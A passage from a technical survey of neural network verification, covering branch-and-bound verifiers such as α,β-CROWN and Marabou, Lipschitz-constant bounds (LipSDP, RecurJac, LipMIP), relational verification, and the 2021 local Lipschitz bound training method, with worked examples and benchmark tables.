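In a deep network, the β terms enter at the layer where the split occurred, and backward substitution carries them to the input with the other terms. Any β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound, as does any a from 0 to 1 for the lower line, so the verifier can adjust the β and a values to raise the bound. Once every ReLU is decided, no relaxation remains, so the full search is complete. A search that stops early still gives a valid lower bound.

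Splitting one ReLU can also settle others, because the added condition narrows their ranges. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (Duong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the search on a network with two inputs and four hidden ReLUs. The first lower bound on the margin is −0.1663. Linear programming narrows the neurons' ranges, which shows that one ReLU is always on and raises the bound to −0.0942. The search then splits another ReLU. When that ReLU is off, the bound rises to 0.0001, just enough to prove that case, but when it is on, the bound barely improves, to −0.0941, and the search has to split again. The paper's tool, VeriStable, looks for newly settled ReLUs after every split and works on several branches in parallel. It solved 12 times as many problems as its predecessor.

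The CROWN methods have a large advantage over general solvers in parallel work, because every case needs the same matrix multiplications with slightly different lines, and graphics processors (GPUs) are built for that. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, say that the verifier α,β-CROWN, which combines these techniques, can process tens of thousands of cases at once. Their tutorial applies it to controllers, where a property may depend on only a few inputs. There the verifier divides the input region itself into smaller boxes, which tightens every relaxation inside them.

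### Choosing what to split

Each unhelpful split can double the remaining work, so verifiers spend some computation on choosing where to split. A common rule, BaBSR, quickly estimates how much each split would improve the bound. Filtered smart branching (FSB), the usual rule in α,β-CROWN, takes the best candidates from BaBSR and computes the bounds each split would produce before choosing one.

Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, look two splits ahead instead of one, but only near the start of the search, where a bad choice slows it most. In Marabou, they score a candidate split by the number of other ReLUs that become decided in each of its two cases. If the numbers are p and q, the score is pq/(p + q + 1). This favours balanced splits, because both cases must eventually be solved. A split that decides nine ReLUs in one case and one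 in the other scores about 0.8, while one that decides five in each scores about 2.3.

In α,β-CROWN, lookahead made the proofs that needed splitting 15% to 24% faster on average, but it solved only two more problems out of 1,072 (619 instead of 617). The gains in Marabou were larger but varied more. On 235 problems about patterns of neuron activity, the number solved with BaBSR rose from 30 to 47. On 120 problems from networks used in computer systems, the number solved stayed at 80 with BaBSR but rose from 82 to 94 with Marabou's own branching rule. On the MNIST networks, the change ranged from −3 to +11.

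The extra calculation for lookahead saves time only on hard problems. It increased the time for one easy problem from 0.22 to 2.48 seconds and reduced the time for one hard problem from 538 to 66 seconds.

### Learning from finished cases

A verifier can also reuse what it has proved. Suppose it shows that no counterexample exists when ReLUs 1 and 2 are on and ReLU 3 is off. Let r1, r2 and r3 be variables that equal 1 when the corresponding ReLU is on and 0 when it is off. The inequality

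r1 + r2 − r3 ≤ 1

rules out exactly this combination and no other. Such an inequality is a cutting plane, or cut. The relaxed problem lets each r take any value between 0 and 1, so the cut can tighten bounds even in branches that haven't split those three ReLUs yet. α,β-CROWN collects cuts of this form with a method called BICCOS, and Marabou collects similar ones with a method called PICID.

Shorter cuts rule out more branches. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (Davis and Wu, 2026) shortens them by finding out how the ReLUs depend on each other. Before the search starts, the method fixes each undecided ReLU first on and then off, quickly recomputes the bounds, and records which other ReLUs each setting decides. If ReLU 2 must be on whenever ReLU 1 is on, the cut above doesn't need to mention ReLU 2. A SAT solver combines these facts, and if the choices made in a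 branch contradict each other, it can discard the branch without computing any bounds.

In Marabou, this raised the number of properties proved on every benchmark:

| Benchmark | Proofs with PICID | Proofs with lemmas added |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 99 | 124 |
| MNIST | 102 | 137 |
| SafeNLP (text classifiers) | 242 | 266 |

On SafeNLP, however, the number of counterexamples found fell from 596 to 575. Davis and Wu explain that the lemmas change the order of the search, which can delay reaching the branch that contains a counterexample. A proof has to cover every branch, so the order matters less.

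α,β-CROWN again benefited less, with one to four extra proofs on each of four benchmarks. On one CIFAR-10 network, the average number of cases fell from 9,096 to 2,652, but this gave only two more proofs and cut the average time from 17.9 to 16.1 seconds. Processing many cases at once is already so fast that avoiding some of them saves little time.

### Better upper bounds

Most of this work raises the lower bound on the margin. A good upper bound also helps, because a negative one comes with a counterexample, which ends the search. α,β-CROWN therefore runs an attack before computing bounds.

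Li, Kazi and colleagues (2026), in *E-Globe*, replace the attack with an exact description of the network. For each undecided ReLU with input z and output y, they introduce two numbers p and q that satisfy

z = p − q, y = p, p ≥ 0, q ≥ 0 and pq = 0.

The last condition forces at least one of them to be zero, so y equals z when z is positive and zero otherwise. A nonlinear solver then searches for the lowest margin. It may stop at a local minimum, but any solution it finds corresponds to a real input, up to a tiny numerical tolerance, so the margin there is a valid upper bound on the lowest margin.

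On 100 CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.03, E-Globe's upper bound was on average 0.003 away from the true minimum, compared with 0.204 for the projected gradient descent attack. The paper reports an upper bound from the attack on only 42% of the images, because it counts only those where the attack found a counterexample. This is too strict, since the margin at any point the attack visits is an upper bound. The attack took about 0.002 seconds per image, while E-Globe's solver could take up to 30 seconds.

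E-Globe combines these upper bounds with lower bounds from β-CROWN and stops when the two are close enough. If the lower bound is still negative and the upper bound positive, robustness is undecided, so the method is incomplete. E-Globe also uses the solver's answer to guide branching, preferring splits that match the on-off pattern at the lowest point found so far. On one difficult image, this raised the lower bound faster than FSB did, with a clear difference after about 200 rounds of splitting, but a single image is too little evidence to judge the branching rule. The upper bounds have better support, especially for problems with more than about 120 undecided ReLUs, where finding the exact minimum with a mixed-integer solver typically took about 100 times as long.

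## Lipschitz constants as a measure of worst-case instability

The methods so far bound a margin near one input at a time. A Lipschitz constant limits how fast the output can change, and a global one applies to every input. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) bounded this rate in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, the paper that named adversarial examples. For every image they tried, they found a hardly visible change that made the network misclassify it. Such changes made AlexNet, which classifies ImageNet photographs, label a series of unrelated pictures "ostrich".

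Their MNIST tests show how far the worst case can be from the average. They added random noise so strong that the digits were hardly readable, and about half were still classified correctly. Adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

### Multiplying the layers' norms

A weight matrix W lengthens some vectors more than others. The largest factor by which it can lengthen any vector is its largest singular value, also called its spectral norm and written ‖W‖. When two inputs pass through a layer, the added constants cancel in the difference, and a ReLU never moves two values further apart. The layer can therefore increase the ℓ2 distance between them by a factor of at most ‖W‖. For a network with k layers,

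‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ ‖Wₖ‖ · … · ‖W₁‖ · ‖x′ − x‖.

Szegedy and colleagues computed these factors for AlexNet. The five convolutional layers had bounds of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11, and the three fully connected layers had 3.12, 4 and 4. Their product, which excludes the layers that normalise contrast, is about 793,000. Under this bound, if pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing one colour value of one pixel by a single step out of 255 could move the output by about 3,100.

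Szegedy and colleagues stress that these figures are only upper bounds on AlexNet's instability. Small bounds rule out adversarial examples, but large ones do not show that any exist. To reach the full product of the layers' bounds, a change would have to leave each layer in exactly the direction that the next layer lengthens most, and there may be no input that produces such a change. They suggested penalizing each layer's bound during training.

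### Global and local constants

The Lipschitz constant of f over a set of inputs X is

L = sup ‖f(y) − f(x)‖ / ‖y − x‖ over all x ≠ y in X.

This is the global constant if X contains every possible input, and the local constant if X is the perturbation region around one input. The local constant can't exceed the global one because it covers fewer pairs of inputs. Any number larger than the constant is also a valid bound.

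For a function with one output, such as a margin, L over a convex region equals the largest gradient in the region. If the ℓ2 norm measures the input change, the size of a gradient is its ordinary length. For the ℓ∞ norm, it is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The example network has four linear pieces, so its gradients are easy to list:

| ReLUs that are on | Margin g | Gradient | Length | Sum of absolute values |
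|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2x2 + 0.5 | (0, 2) | 2 | 2 |
| First only | x1 + x2 + 0.5 | (1, 1) | 1.41 | 2 |
| Second only | −x1 + x2 + 0.5 | (−1, 1) | 1.41 | 2 |
| Neither | 0.5 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The global constant is therefore 2 in both norms. Each of the two weight matrices has spectral norm √2, so the product bound for ℓ2 is also 2, which is exact here. The local constant can be smaller. Within a distance of 0.7 of the input (0, 1), only the first ReLU is on, so the local ℓ2 constant is √2, or about 1.41.

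### From a constant to a certificate

Suppose that L is an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant for the list of logits and that an input moves by at most ε. The logits then move by at most εL in total. To reduce a margin as much as possible with that movement, the predicted class's logit should fall by εL/√2 and the rival's should rise by the same amount. Together these changes reduce the margin by √2·εL. The decision is therefore safe if every margin at the original input exceeds

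√2 · ε · L.

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) prove this condition geometrically in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*. In logit space, the distance from the network's output to the nearest point where two classes tie is the margin divided by √2.

The factor of √2 isn't needed when L is a Lipschitz constant of the margin itself, as it is for g. At the input (1, 0.5), the margin is 1.5 and L = 2, so the certified ℓ2 radius is 1.5/2 = 0.75. Working from the two logits instead of the margin gives the same radius, because their joint Lipschitz constant is √2, and multiplying it by the factor of √2 gives 2.

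This disc of radius 0.75 covers the square in which each coordinate moves by up to 0.5, because the corners are 0.71 away. It doesn't cover the square for 0.6, whose corners are 0.85 away. The ℓ∞ constant is also 2, but it certifies both squares, since it certifies every square with a half-width below 0.75. The ℓ2 constant fails to certify the larger square only because the disc must contain the whole square, and the loss from this requirement grows with the number of inputs.

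### Why the product is loose

The product bound ignores whether successive layers stretch the same directions and that some ReLUs are never active together. For example, if the first layer multiplies only x1 by 10 and the second layer multiplies only the second value by 10, each layer has norm 10 and the product bound is 100. The true constant is 10, because no value is multiplied twice.

The ReLU network from the Reluplex illustration computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals |x| and so has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Both layers have norm √2, so the product of their norms is 2. The product is larger because it includes contributions from both ReLUs to the same change, although only one is active at any nonzero x.

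The choice of norm matters here too. For ℓ∞, the norm of a matrix is the largest sum of absolute values in any row. In the main example, this norm is 2 for each layer, so the product is 4, twice the true constant. The certified radius falls to 1.5/4 = 0.375, the same as with interval propagation.

### Bounding every derivative

The Jacobian of a network is the matrix of derivatives of each output with respect to each input. For a ReLU network, it is the product of the weight matrices, with each ReLU contributing a factor of 1 if it is on and 0 if it is off. Near a given input, many of these factors are known, and only those of the undecided ReLUs could be either 0 or 1.

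*RecurJac* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2018) uses this to bound the local constant. It first finds the range of every neuron with a method such as CROWN, then works backwards from the output, bounding the derivatives one layer at a time. If the sign of the output's derivative with respect to an undecided neuron is known, the method can fix that neuron's factor at its worst-case value and merge the weight matrices on either side, which leaves a shallower network to bound. An earlier method, Fast-Lip, carried ranges from layer to layer without this step, and its bounds became very loose in deep networks.

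The largest network tested, for CIFAR-10, had ten layers and 7,808 hidden neurons. RecurJac took 10.5 seconds on one processor core to compute a local constant, compared with 2.4 seconds for Fast-Lip. For small regions, RecurJac's constants were up to a hundred times smaller than Fast-Lip's. As the region grew, they levelled off at a value that held globally and was still orders of magnitude below the product of the norms. These comparisons used one randomly chosen image per dataset.

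On an adversarially trained three-layer MNIST network, RecurJac certified an average ℓ∞ radius of 0.116 within which the prediction could not change to the runner-up class, compared with 0.096 for Fast-Lip. Both radii are less than half the maximum perturbation of 0.3 used in training.

Using one constant for the whole region also makes the certified radius smaller than necessary, because the steepest part is some distance from the input. Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh therefore add up local constants over a series of growing balls. At the input (0, 1) in the example, the margin is 1.5. The constant is √2 up to a distance of 0.71 and 2 beyond that. The margin can fall by 1 over the first 0.71 and by the remaining 0.5 over another 0.25, so the certified radius is about 0.96. The global constant alone gives 0.75, and the nearest point of class B is 1.27 away.

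Shi and colleagues (2022) later treated the Jacobian computation as a network and applied CROWN-style linear bounds to it, using branch and bound to tighten them.

### Semidefinite programming

Fazlyab and colleagues bound the global ℓ2 constant without working out which ReLUs are on. If a ReLU's input changes by s, its output changes by some t with the same sign and no larger size, so

t(s − t) ≥ 0.

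Their method, LipSDP, collects one such inequality per neuron, gives each a weight, and chooses the weights that prove the smallest possible L. Finding these weights is a semidefinite program, a convex optimisation problem over matrices, so a solver can find them. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a systematic review, classifies the method as a convex relaxation, like the triangles that replace ReLUs in robustness proofs.

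The absolute-value network shows how the inequalities combine. Let the input change by d and the two ReLU outputs by p and q. Then

d² − (p + q)² = (d − p + q)² + 2p(d − p) + 2q(−d − q).

The first term on the right is a square, and the ReLU inequalities make the other terms nonnegative. The output change p + q therefore never exceeds d, which proves that the exact constant is 1, whereas the product gave 2.

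On MNIST networks with five hidden layers, the version with one weight per neuron gave tighter bounds than two earlier methods. The version with one weight per layer is faster but gives looser bounds. For a single hidden layer of 500 neurons, the per-neuron version took 5 seconds and the per-layer version took 3. For 3,000 neurons, they took about 12 and 8 minutes. Fazlyab and colleagues also handled a network with 50,000 hidden neurons in about 12 and 4 minutes, but only by splitting its 500 layers into groups of five and multiplying the groups' constants, which brings back some of the looseness of the product with each split.

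Later work has reduced the computation required. Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, replace the one large matrix constraint with an equivalent set of smaller ones, which helps most in deep networks and loses no accuracy. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) still describes such methods as much less scalable than multiplying norms.

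A semidefinite program can also bound the local constant. In *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs*, Ebihara, Dai and colleagues (2023) add a test that can confirm when their bound is exact. Their programs are intractable for networks with hundreds of ReLUs, so they first build a smaller network that behaves identically near the chosen input.

### Exact constants and their cost

*Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) introduces LipMIP, a method that computes the constant exactly for the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms. LipMIP extends the mixed-integer encoding of Tjeng and colleagues from the network's outputs to its derivatives, and the solver searches for the largest gradient in the region. If the solver stops early, it still returns a valid upper bound.

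A ReLU has no derivative at zero. Standard software uses 0 there, which can give a wrong answer. For example, the function 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals x everywhere, so its slope is always 1, but the software computes a slope of 2 at x = 0. Jordan and Dimakis prove that such errors can occur only in networks whose weights satisfy special relationships, and that such networks make up a vanishing fraction of all networks.

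Because they had exact values, they could measure how wrong other methods were. The table covers networks with 60 hidden neurons, trained to tell a 1 from a 7 in MNIST, and networks with 70 hidden neurons, trained on synthetic data with ten inputs. A negative error means the estimate was too low.

| Method | Result | MNIST time (s) | MNIST error | Synthetic time (s) | Synthetic error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
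| Largest gradient at random points | Lower bound | 0.33 | −42% | 0.30 | −33% |
| CLEVER, which extrapolates from sampled gradients | Estimate | 20.6 | −37% | 1.8 | +28% |
| LipMIP | Exact | 69 | 0% | 39 | 0% |
| LipMIP without whole-number constraints | Upper bound | 0.23 | +39% | 0.03 | +362% |
| Fast-Lip | Upper bound | 0.002 | +63% | 0.001 | +388% |
| LipSDP | Upper bound | 20.6 | +114% | 2.7 | +39% |
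| Product of norms | Upper bound | under 0.001 | +213% | under 0.001 | +997% |

LipSDP and the product are at a disadvantage here because they bound a global ℓ2 constant, while the test was for a local ℓ∞ constant. The first two rows are relevant to tools such as DeepGO that estimate the constant from samples. On the MNIST networks, random sampling underestimated the true value by more than 40%.

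The errors of the other methods grew as a network trained, so a trend in a loose bound may not reflect a trend in the true constant. Jordan and Dimakis used LipMIP to track the true constant on synthetic data. They found that adversarial training lowered it most, while penalising large weights gave a higher constant than no penalty, although one might expect such a penalty to make a network smoother.

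Computing Lipschitz constants exactly is unlikely to be feasible for large networks. Earlier researchers had shown that finding the global ℓ2 constant is NP-hard. Jordan and Dimakis show that even approximating the constant is hard for the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms. If the exponential time hypothesis is true, meaning that no algorithm can solve 3-SAT in less than exponential time, then no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate within a factor of d¹⁻ᶜ of the true constant, for any c > 0, where d measures the size of the network. The proof relates the constant to the size of the largest set of points in a graph with no two connected, which is known to be extremely hard to approximate. As with the hardness of verification, this result concerns the worst case, so a fast method may still be accurate on many networks.

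### Comparing two copies of a network

A Lipschitz constant must hold for pairs of inputs at every distance. Often the question is narrower: if two inputs differ by at most ε, how far apart can the outputs be? A network is globally robust in this sense if

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ δ whenever ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ ε,

for all x and x′ in a stated domain. A Lipschitz constant gives δ = Lε, but the true limit can be lower if the steepest part of the function is shorter than ε.

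To bound δ directly, a verifier can encode two copies of the network and maximise the difference between their outputs, as Katz and colleagues did on small networks with Reluplex. Relaxing each copy separately gives loose bounds. Suppose a ReLU's input z lies between −1 and 1 and differs by at most 0.1 between the copies. The true outputs also differ by at most 0.1, but the triangle relaxation allows one copy to output 0 at z = 0 while the other outputs 0.55 at z = 0.1.

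In *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding*, Wang, Huang and Zhu therefore link each neuron to its counterpart in the other copy. They also divide the network into short groups of layers and relax most of the ReLUs, treating only selected ones exactly. On a network with 64 hidden neurons that predicts a car's fuel consumption, this method took 50 seconds, while two exact methods failed to finish within 24 hours. On smaller networks, where exact answers were available, its bounds were 13% to 40% too high.

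Its largest test was an MNIST network with 5,824 hidden neurons and input changes of up to 2/255. After 3.5 hours, it proved that one output could change by at most 1.521. An attack on the images in the dataset found a change of 0.519, so the true maximum lies between the two.

Wang and colleagues also applied the method to a simulated car that follows another, using a network to estimate the distance from camera images. They analyzed the controller and found that the car stays safe if the estimate is never wrong by more than 0.14. The network's largest error on the dataset was 0.073, and they proved that changing every pixel by up to 2/255 could add at most 0.0568, for a total of 0.1298. Because the 0.073 was only measured on the dataset, the safety argument also assumes that no other unperturbed image produces a larger error. In more than 1,000 minutes of simulation with attacks of this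 size, the error stayed within the 0.14 limit. With changes of up to 10/255, about 17% of the simulations reached an unsafe state.

Verifiers that compare runs can also use branch and bound. RABBit, an earlier tool, checks whether one change can fool a network on many inputs, and it splits on whether a ReLU is on in a single run. SABRE, introduced by Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, instead splits on which of two runs gives a neuron the higher input. If the first run's input is higher by s, its output is higher by between 0 and s. When the sign of this difference is unknown, a linear relaxation has to cover both cases and much of the space between them. SABRE is sound but incomplete, because knowing which input is higher does not determine the exact difference in outputs.

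Fukuda and colleagues tested SABRE on 817 problems with networks of 305 to 9,518 neurons. RaVeN, a verifier that doesn't split, solved 115. Of the rest, SABRE solved 204, while splitting on individual ReLUs solved 93 or 98, depending on how the tool chose them. On CIFAR-10, however, splitting on individual ReLUs solved up to 31 further problems and SABRE solved 23. The researchers attribute this to the network's many undecided ReLUs, which reduce the benefit of each split when the two inputs are very close. For the image networks, each proof covers every pair of inputs in a small box around one picture, with a half-width of at most 12/256, but doesn't extend to images outside it.

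### Why small changes can be enough

An upper bound on the slope can prove stability but not instability. To prove that a nearby adversarial example exists, one needs a lower bound on the slope that holds far enough to reach the class boundary. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, provide one for convolutional networks with random weights and two classes, where the sign of a single output determines the class. With high probability:

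1. The output at the given input is at most some constant a in size.
2. The gradient there has a length of at least C.
3. Within a distance of 2a/C, the gradient changes by at most C/3.

The gradient therefore has length at least 2C/3 throughout that ball. Following it downhill for a distance of 2a/C lowers a positive output by at least 4a/3, which is more than a, so the sign changes. If the output is negative, following the gradient uphill changes the sign by the same argument. A further argument shows that, with probability at least 95%, a single straight step along the original gradient is enough to change the sign.

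The constants a and C don't depend on the number of input values d, while the length of a typical image grows in proportion to √d. The necessary change therefore shrinks as 1/√d relative to the image's length. No general result could do much better, because even a random linear classifier requires a change of about ‖x‖/√d.

The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers, restricts how their widths can vary, and requires a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU. Daniely and Mehalel expect similar ideas to work for ReLU. More importantly, the theorem assumes random weights, as in a network before training. The result suggests that a network can be vulnerable to small adversarial changes without any fault in its training, but it doesn't show that a trained network must be vulnerable, and training can be designed to reduce the slope.

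## The 2021 method: training with a local Lipschitz bound

Keeping a network's slope low during training requires a bound that is quick to compute and easy to differentiate, because the weights change after every batch of images. The product of the layers' norms meets both conditions. But it is loose, so a network trained to keep it small ends up flatter than certification requires and loses accuracy on ordinary images. Semidefinite and mixed-integer programs give tighter bounds, but their solvers are too slow for training and hard to differentiate through. Yujia Huang and colleagues kept the product of norms but made it smaller near each training image by first deleting the parts of the weight matrices that have no effect there.

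### Deleting constant neurons

Take an input x and the ℓ2 ball of radius ε around it. Interval propagation gives a range, from l to u, for the input of each neuron. If u ≤ 0, the neuron's ReLU outputs zero everywhere in the ball, so it can't pass on any change. The method deletes the row of the weight matrix that feeds this neuron and the column of the next matrix that reads its output. The local bound is the product of the spectral norms of what remains:

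L(x) = ‖Vₖ‖ · … · ‖V₁‖,

where Vᵢ is the weight matrix Wᵢ after the deletions.

This bound is valid because, for any two inputs from the ball, layer i increases the distance between their activations by a factor of at most ‖Vᵢ‖. A constant neuron has the same output for both inputs, so the deleted rows and columns would have contributed nothing to the difference. At every other neuron, the ReLU can't increase the difference.

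In the example network, the second ReLU receives z2 = x1 − x2. At the input (0, 1), z2 is −1, and within a radius of 0.7 it can change by at most 0.7 × √2, or about 0.99, so the ReLU is always off in that region. After the deletions, the first matrix is the single row (1, 1), with norm √2, and the second is the number 1. The local bound is √2, which is exact here, while the global product is 2.

Plain interval propagation would have missed this, because it encloses the disc in a square with a half-width of 0.7, where z2 can reach 0.4. Huang and colleagues therefore compute a second range for each neuron by multiplying the length of its row of weights by the largest possible ℓ2 change in the previous layer. At each end, they keep the tighter of the two limits. They took this step from box constraint propagation (BCP), a training method that Lee, Lee and Park published in 2020. BCP also used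 local ranges, but it relied on the global product of norms to limit the ℓ2 change. As far as Huang and colleagues knew, nobody had trained with a local Lipschitz bound before.

### Why the result never exceeds the global product

The proof needs only one fact, that deleting a row or column never increases a matrix's spectral norm. Let A′ be the matrix A with an extra row r. For any vector v,

‖A′v‖² = ‖Av‖² + (r·v)² ≥ ‖Av‖².

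The vector that A lengthens most is thus lengthened at least as much by A′, so ‖A′‖ ≥ ‖A‖. The same holds for columns, because a matrix and its transpose have the same spectral norm. Applying this to each deletion in turn gives ‖Vᵢ‖ ≤ ‖Wᵢ‖ for every layer. Multiplying these inequalities shows that L(x) is at most the global product for every input x.

The reduced matrix can have the same norm as the full one even after many deletions. A diagonal matrix with diagonal entries 3, 2 and 1 has norm 3. Deleting its last row leaves the norm at 3, while deleting its first row reduces it to 2. Whether the norm falls depends on whether the deleted rows and columns belong to the directions that the layer lengthens most.

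### ReLUs that are always on

A ReLU that is always on still counts in the bound, because its output changes with its input and its row and column must therefore stay. This can leave the bound very loose. In the earlier example, two layers multiply different values by 10, so the product of norms is 100 but the true constant is 10. If every ReLU between them is always on, the local bound is still 100, even though the network is linear near the input and multiplying the two matrices would give the exact constant.

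Huang and colleagues considered merging matrices in this way, but some ReLUs in a layer are usually undecided. Merging then requires bounding the paths through the always-on ReLUs separately from those through the undecided ones and adding the results. In the example network at (1, 0.5), with an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, the first ReLU is always on and the second is undecided. Each path contributes √2, for a total of 2.83, which is worse than the global product of 2. A network with two hidden layers has four such terms. Leaving the always-on ReLUs alone gives up some tightness but guarantees that the bound is never worse than the global one.

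### Clipped activations

An ordinary ReLU is constant only when its input is negative. To give it another flat part, Huang and colleagues cap its output at a threshold θ:

ReLUθ(z) = min(max(0, z), θ).

Each neuron has its own θ, which the network learns along with its weights. A neuron is now constant if u ≤ 0 or l ≥ θ, and in either case the method deletes the neuron's row and column.

They did something similar for MaxMin, an activation function that takes values in pairs and outputs the larger and the smaller of each pair. MaxMin often works better than ReLU in networks with a small Lipschitz constant, because it only reorders values, whereas a ReLU discards the negative ones. But it has no flat part, so there would be nothing to delete. The clipped version outputs

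min(max(x1, x2), a) and max(min(x1, x2), b),

with learned thresholds a and b. The first output is constant if the larger value is always at least a, and the second if the smaller value is always at most b.

### A worked example

The paper's appendix works through a network with three inputs, two hidden layers of three clipped ReLUs and one output. Both hidden layers have the diagonal weight matrix with entries 3, 2 and 1. The output adds up the last three values, so W₃ = (1, 1, 1), and every threshold θ is 1. The input is (1, −1, 0) and the radius is 0.1. Interval propagation gives these ranges:

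| Neuron | Layer 1 input | Layer 1 output | Layer 2 input | Layer 2 output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 to 3.3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | −2.2 to −1.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.1 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.1 |

The global bound is 3 × 3 × √3 = 9√3, or about 15.6. In both hidden layers, neuron 1 stays at its threshold and neuron 2 stays at zero. Deleting both neurons from each layer leaves each of the three matrices with a single entry of 1, so the local bound is 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. This is the exact local constant, because the output near this input is 1 + ReLU(x3). The output can therefore change by at most 0.1, while the global bound only limits the change to 1.56.

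Most of the improvement comes from clipping. With ordinary ReLUs, neuron 1 would always be on in both layers, and the local bound would be 3 × 3 × √2, or about 12.7. The improvement also depends on the input. At (0.05, 0.05, 0.05), with the same radius, no neuron is constant and the local bound is 15.6, the same as the global one. The method therefore depends on training to make neurons constant near the images.

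### The training loss

The certificate from the previous section guarantees that a decision is safe if every margin exceeds √2·ε·L. The training loss applies the same condition by adding √2·ε·L(x) to every logit except the correct class's. If the correct class still has the highest of these worst-case logits, the network is provably robust at x. Training minimises cross-entropy, a standard measure of classification error, computed on the worst-case logits. It can do this by widening the margins or lowering L(x).

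This is the simplest version, but for most of their results Huang and colleagues used the tighter worst-case logits from BCP. These are calculated by searching for the lowest margin over values of the last hidden layer that satisfy both the ℓ2 and interval limits. They also tried the loss from GloRo, a method described below that adds an extra class for "cannot certify". With the BCP loss, training starts on the ordinary logits and shifts gradually to the worst-case ones. The training radius grows from zero to slightly above the certified radius. For CIFAR-10, it ends at 0.155, while the certified radius is 36/255, or about 0.141.

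Huang and colleagues also designed a sparsity loss to encourage constant neurons. For a neuron with input range l to u, it is

max(0, u) + w·max(0, θ − l).

The first term is zero when the neuron is always off, and the second is zero when it is always at its threshold. A neuron cannot be both, so the terms push it in opposite directions. With w = 1 and a fixed threshold, their sum is no lower for a neuron that is only just constant than for one that varies over an equally wide range. With a smaller w, the loss is lowest when the neuron is off, which may explain why w = 0.1 worked better in the paper's experiments.

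The sparsity loss contributed little to the published results. Its weight was zero for MNIST and CIFAR-10. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, a weight of 0.01 raised certified accuracy from 19.9% to 20.7%, and a weight of 0.1 lowered it to 19.8%.

### Power iteration for every image

Calculating a spectral norm exactly takes a lot of compute, so the method estimates it by power iteration. It starts with a vector, multiplies it by the matrix and then by the matrix's transpose, rescales the result to length 1 and repeats. The vector gradually turns towards the direction that the matrix lengthens most, and the factor by which the matrix lengthens it approaches the spectral norm from below.

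For a global bound, this is cheap. The weights change only slightly between batches, so training can start from the previous batch's vector and needs between one and ten iterations. For a local bound, every image has its own reduced matrices. Huang and colleagues therefore saved a vector for each image and layer and reused it when the same image came round again. The vector is only a starting point, so it can be stored at low precision. The alternative is to start from a random vector each time, which saves memory but needs more iterations, as these results for a CIFAR-10 network show:

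| Starting vector | Iterations | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 76.7% | 0.5% |
| Random | 5 | 73.7% | 46.0% |
| Random | 10 | 72.0% | 51.6% |
| Saved | 2 | 70.7% | 54.3% |

Two iterations from a random start underestimated the norms, so training did little to limit the true norms. The network was the most accurate of the four on clean images, but almost none of its decisions could be certified.

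An estimate that is too low is more serious during certification, because dividing the margin by it gives a radius that is too large. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with bounded Lipschitz constants, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) warn that stopping power iteration early can produce false certificates for this reason. They recommend methods that approach the norm from above, such as Gram iteration, which repeatedly transforms the matrix rather than a vector. When certifying, Huang and colleagues ran power iteration until the vector changed by no more than 0.001 per step. The remaining error is probably small, but it makes the certified radius too large, so the certificates are not strictly proofs.

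### Results in 2021

Each pair of rows below compares the local bound with the best certified accuracy among the other methods Huang and colleagues tested in the same setting. The radii are ℓ2 distances of 1.58 for MNIST and 36/255 for the other datasets. A change of 36/255 spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image alters each value by about two-thirds of one brightness step.

| Dataset and activation | Method | Clean | Under attack | Certified |
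|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ReLU | BCP | 65.7% | 60.8% | 51.3% |
| | Local bound | 70.7% | 64.8% | 54.3% |
| CIFAR-10, MaxMin | Cayley layers | 75.3% | 67.7% | 59.2% |
| | Local bound | 77.4% | 70.4% | 60.7% |
| MNIST, ReLU | GloRo | 92.9% | 68.9% | 50.1% |
| | Local bound | 96.3% | 78.2% | 55.8% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ReLU | BCP | 28.7% | 26.6% | 20.0% |
| | Local bound | 30.8% | 28.4% | 20.7% |
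| Tiny-ImageNet, MaxMin | GloRo | 35.5% | 32.3% | 22.4% |
| | Local bound | 36.9% | 33.3% | 23.4% |

The figures for the local bound are the best of three runs, which slightly overstates the gains. Average certified accuracy over the three runs was 53.96% for the CIFAR-10 ReLU network and 20.5% for the Tiny-ImageNet one. The MNIST result was also not the best known at the time. The MNIST comparison includes only ReLU networks, and GloRo's own paper reports 63% at the same radius.

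Clean accuracy often improved more than certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with ReLU, clean accuracy rose by 5 points and certified accuracy by 3. This fits the original complaint that global bounds make networks flatter than necessary.

The gains depended on training with the bound. When Huang and colleagues applied it to a network already trained with BCP, certified accuracy rose only from 51.3% to 51.8%. The average local bound in that network was 11.08 and the global bound was 11.35, so deleting rows and columns barely tightened the bound. After training with the local bound, the average local bound was 6.68 and the global bound was 7.89. The new network had more varying ReLUs than the BCP network. Training had apparently made the neurons that contributed most to the norms constant, while letting the others vary with the image.

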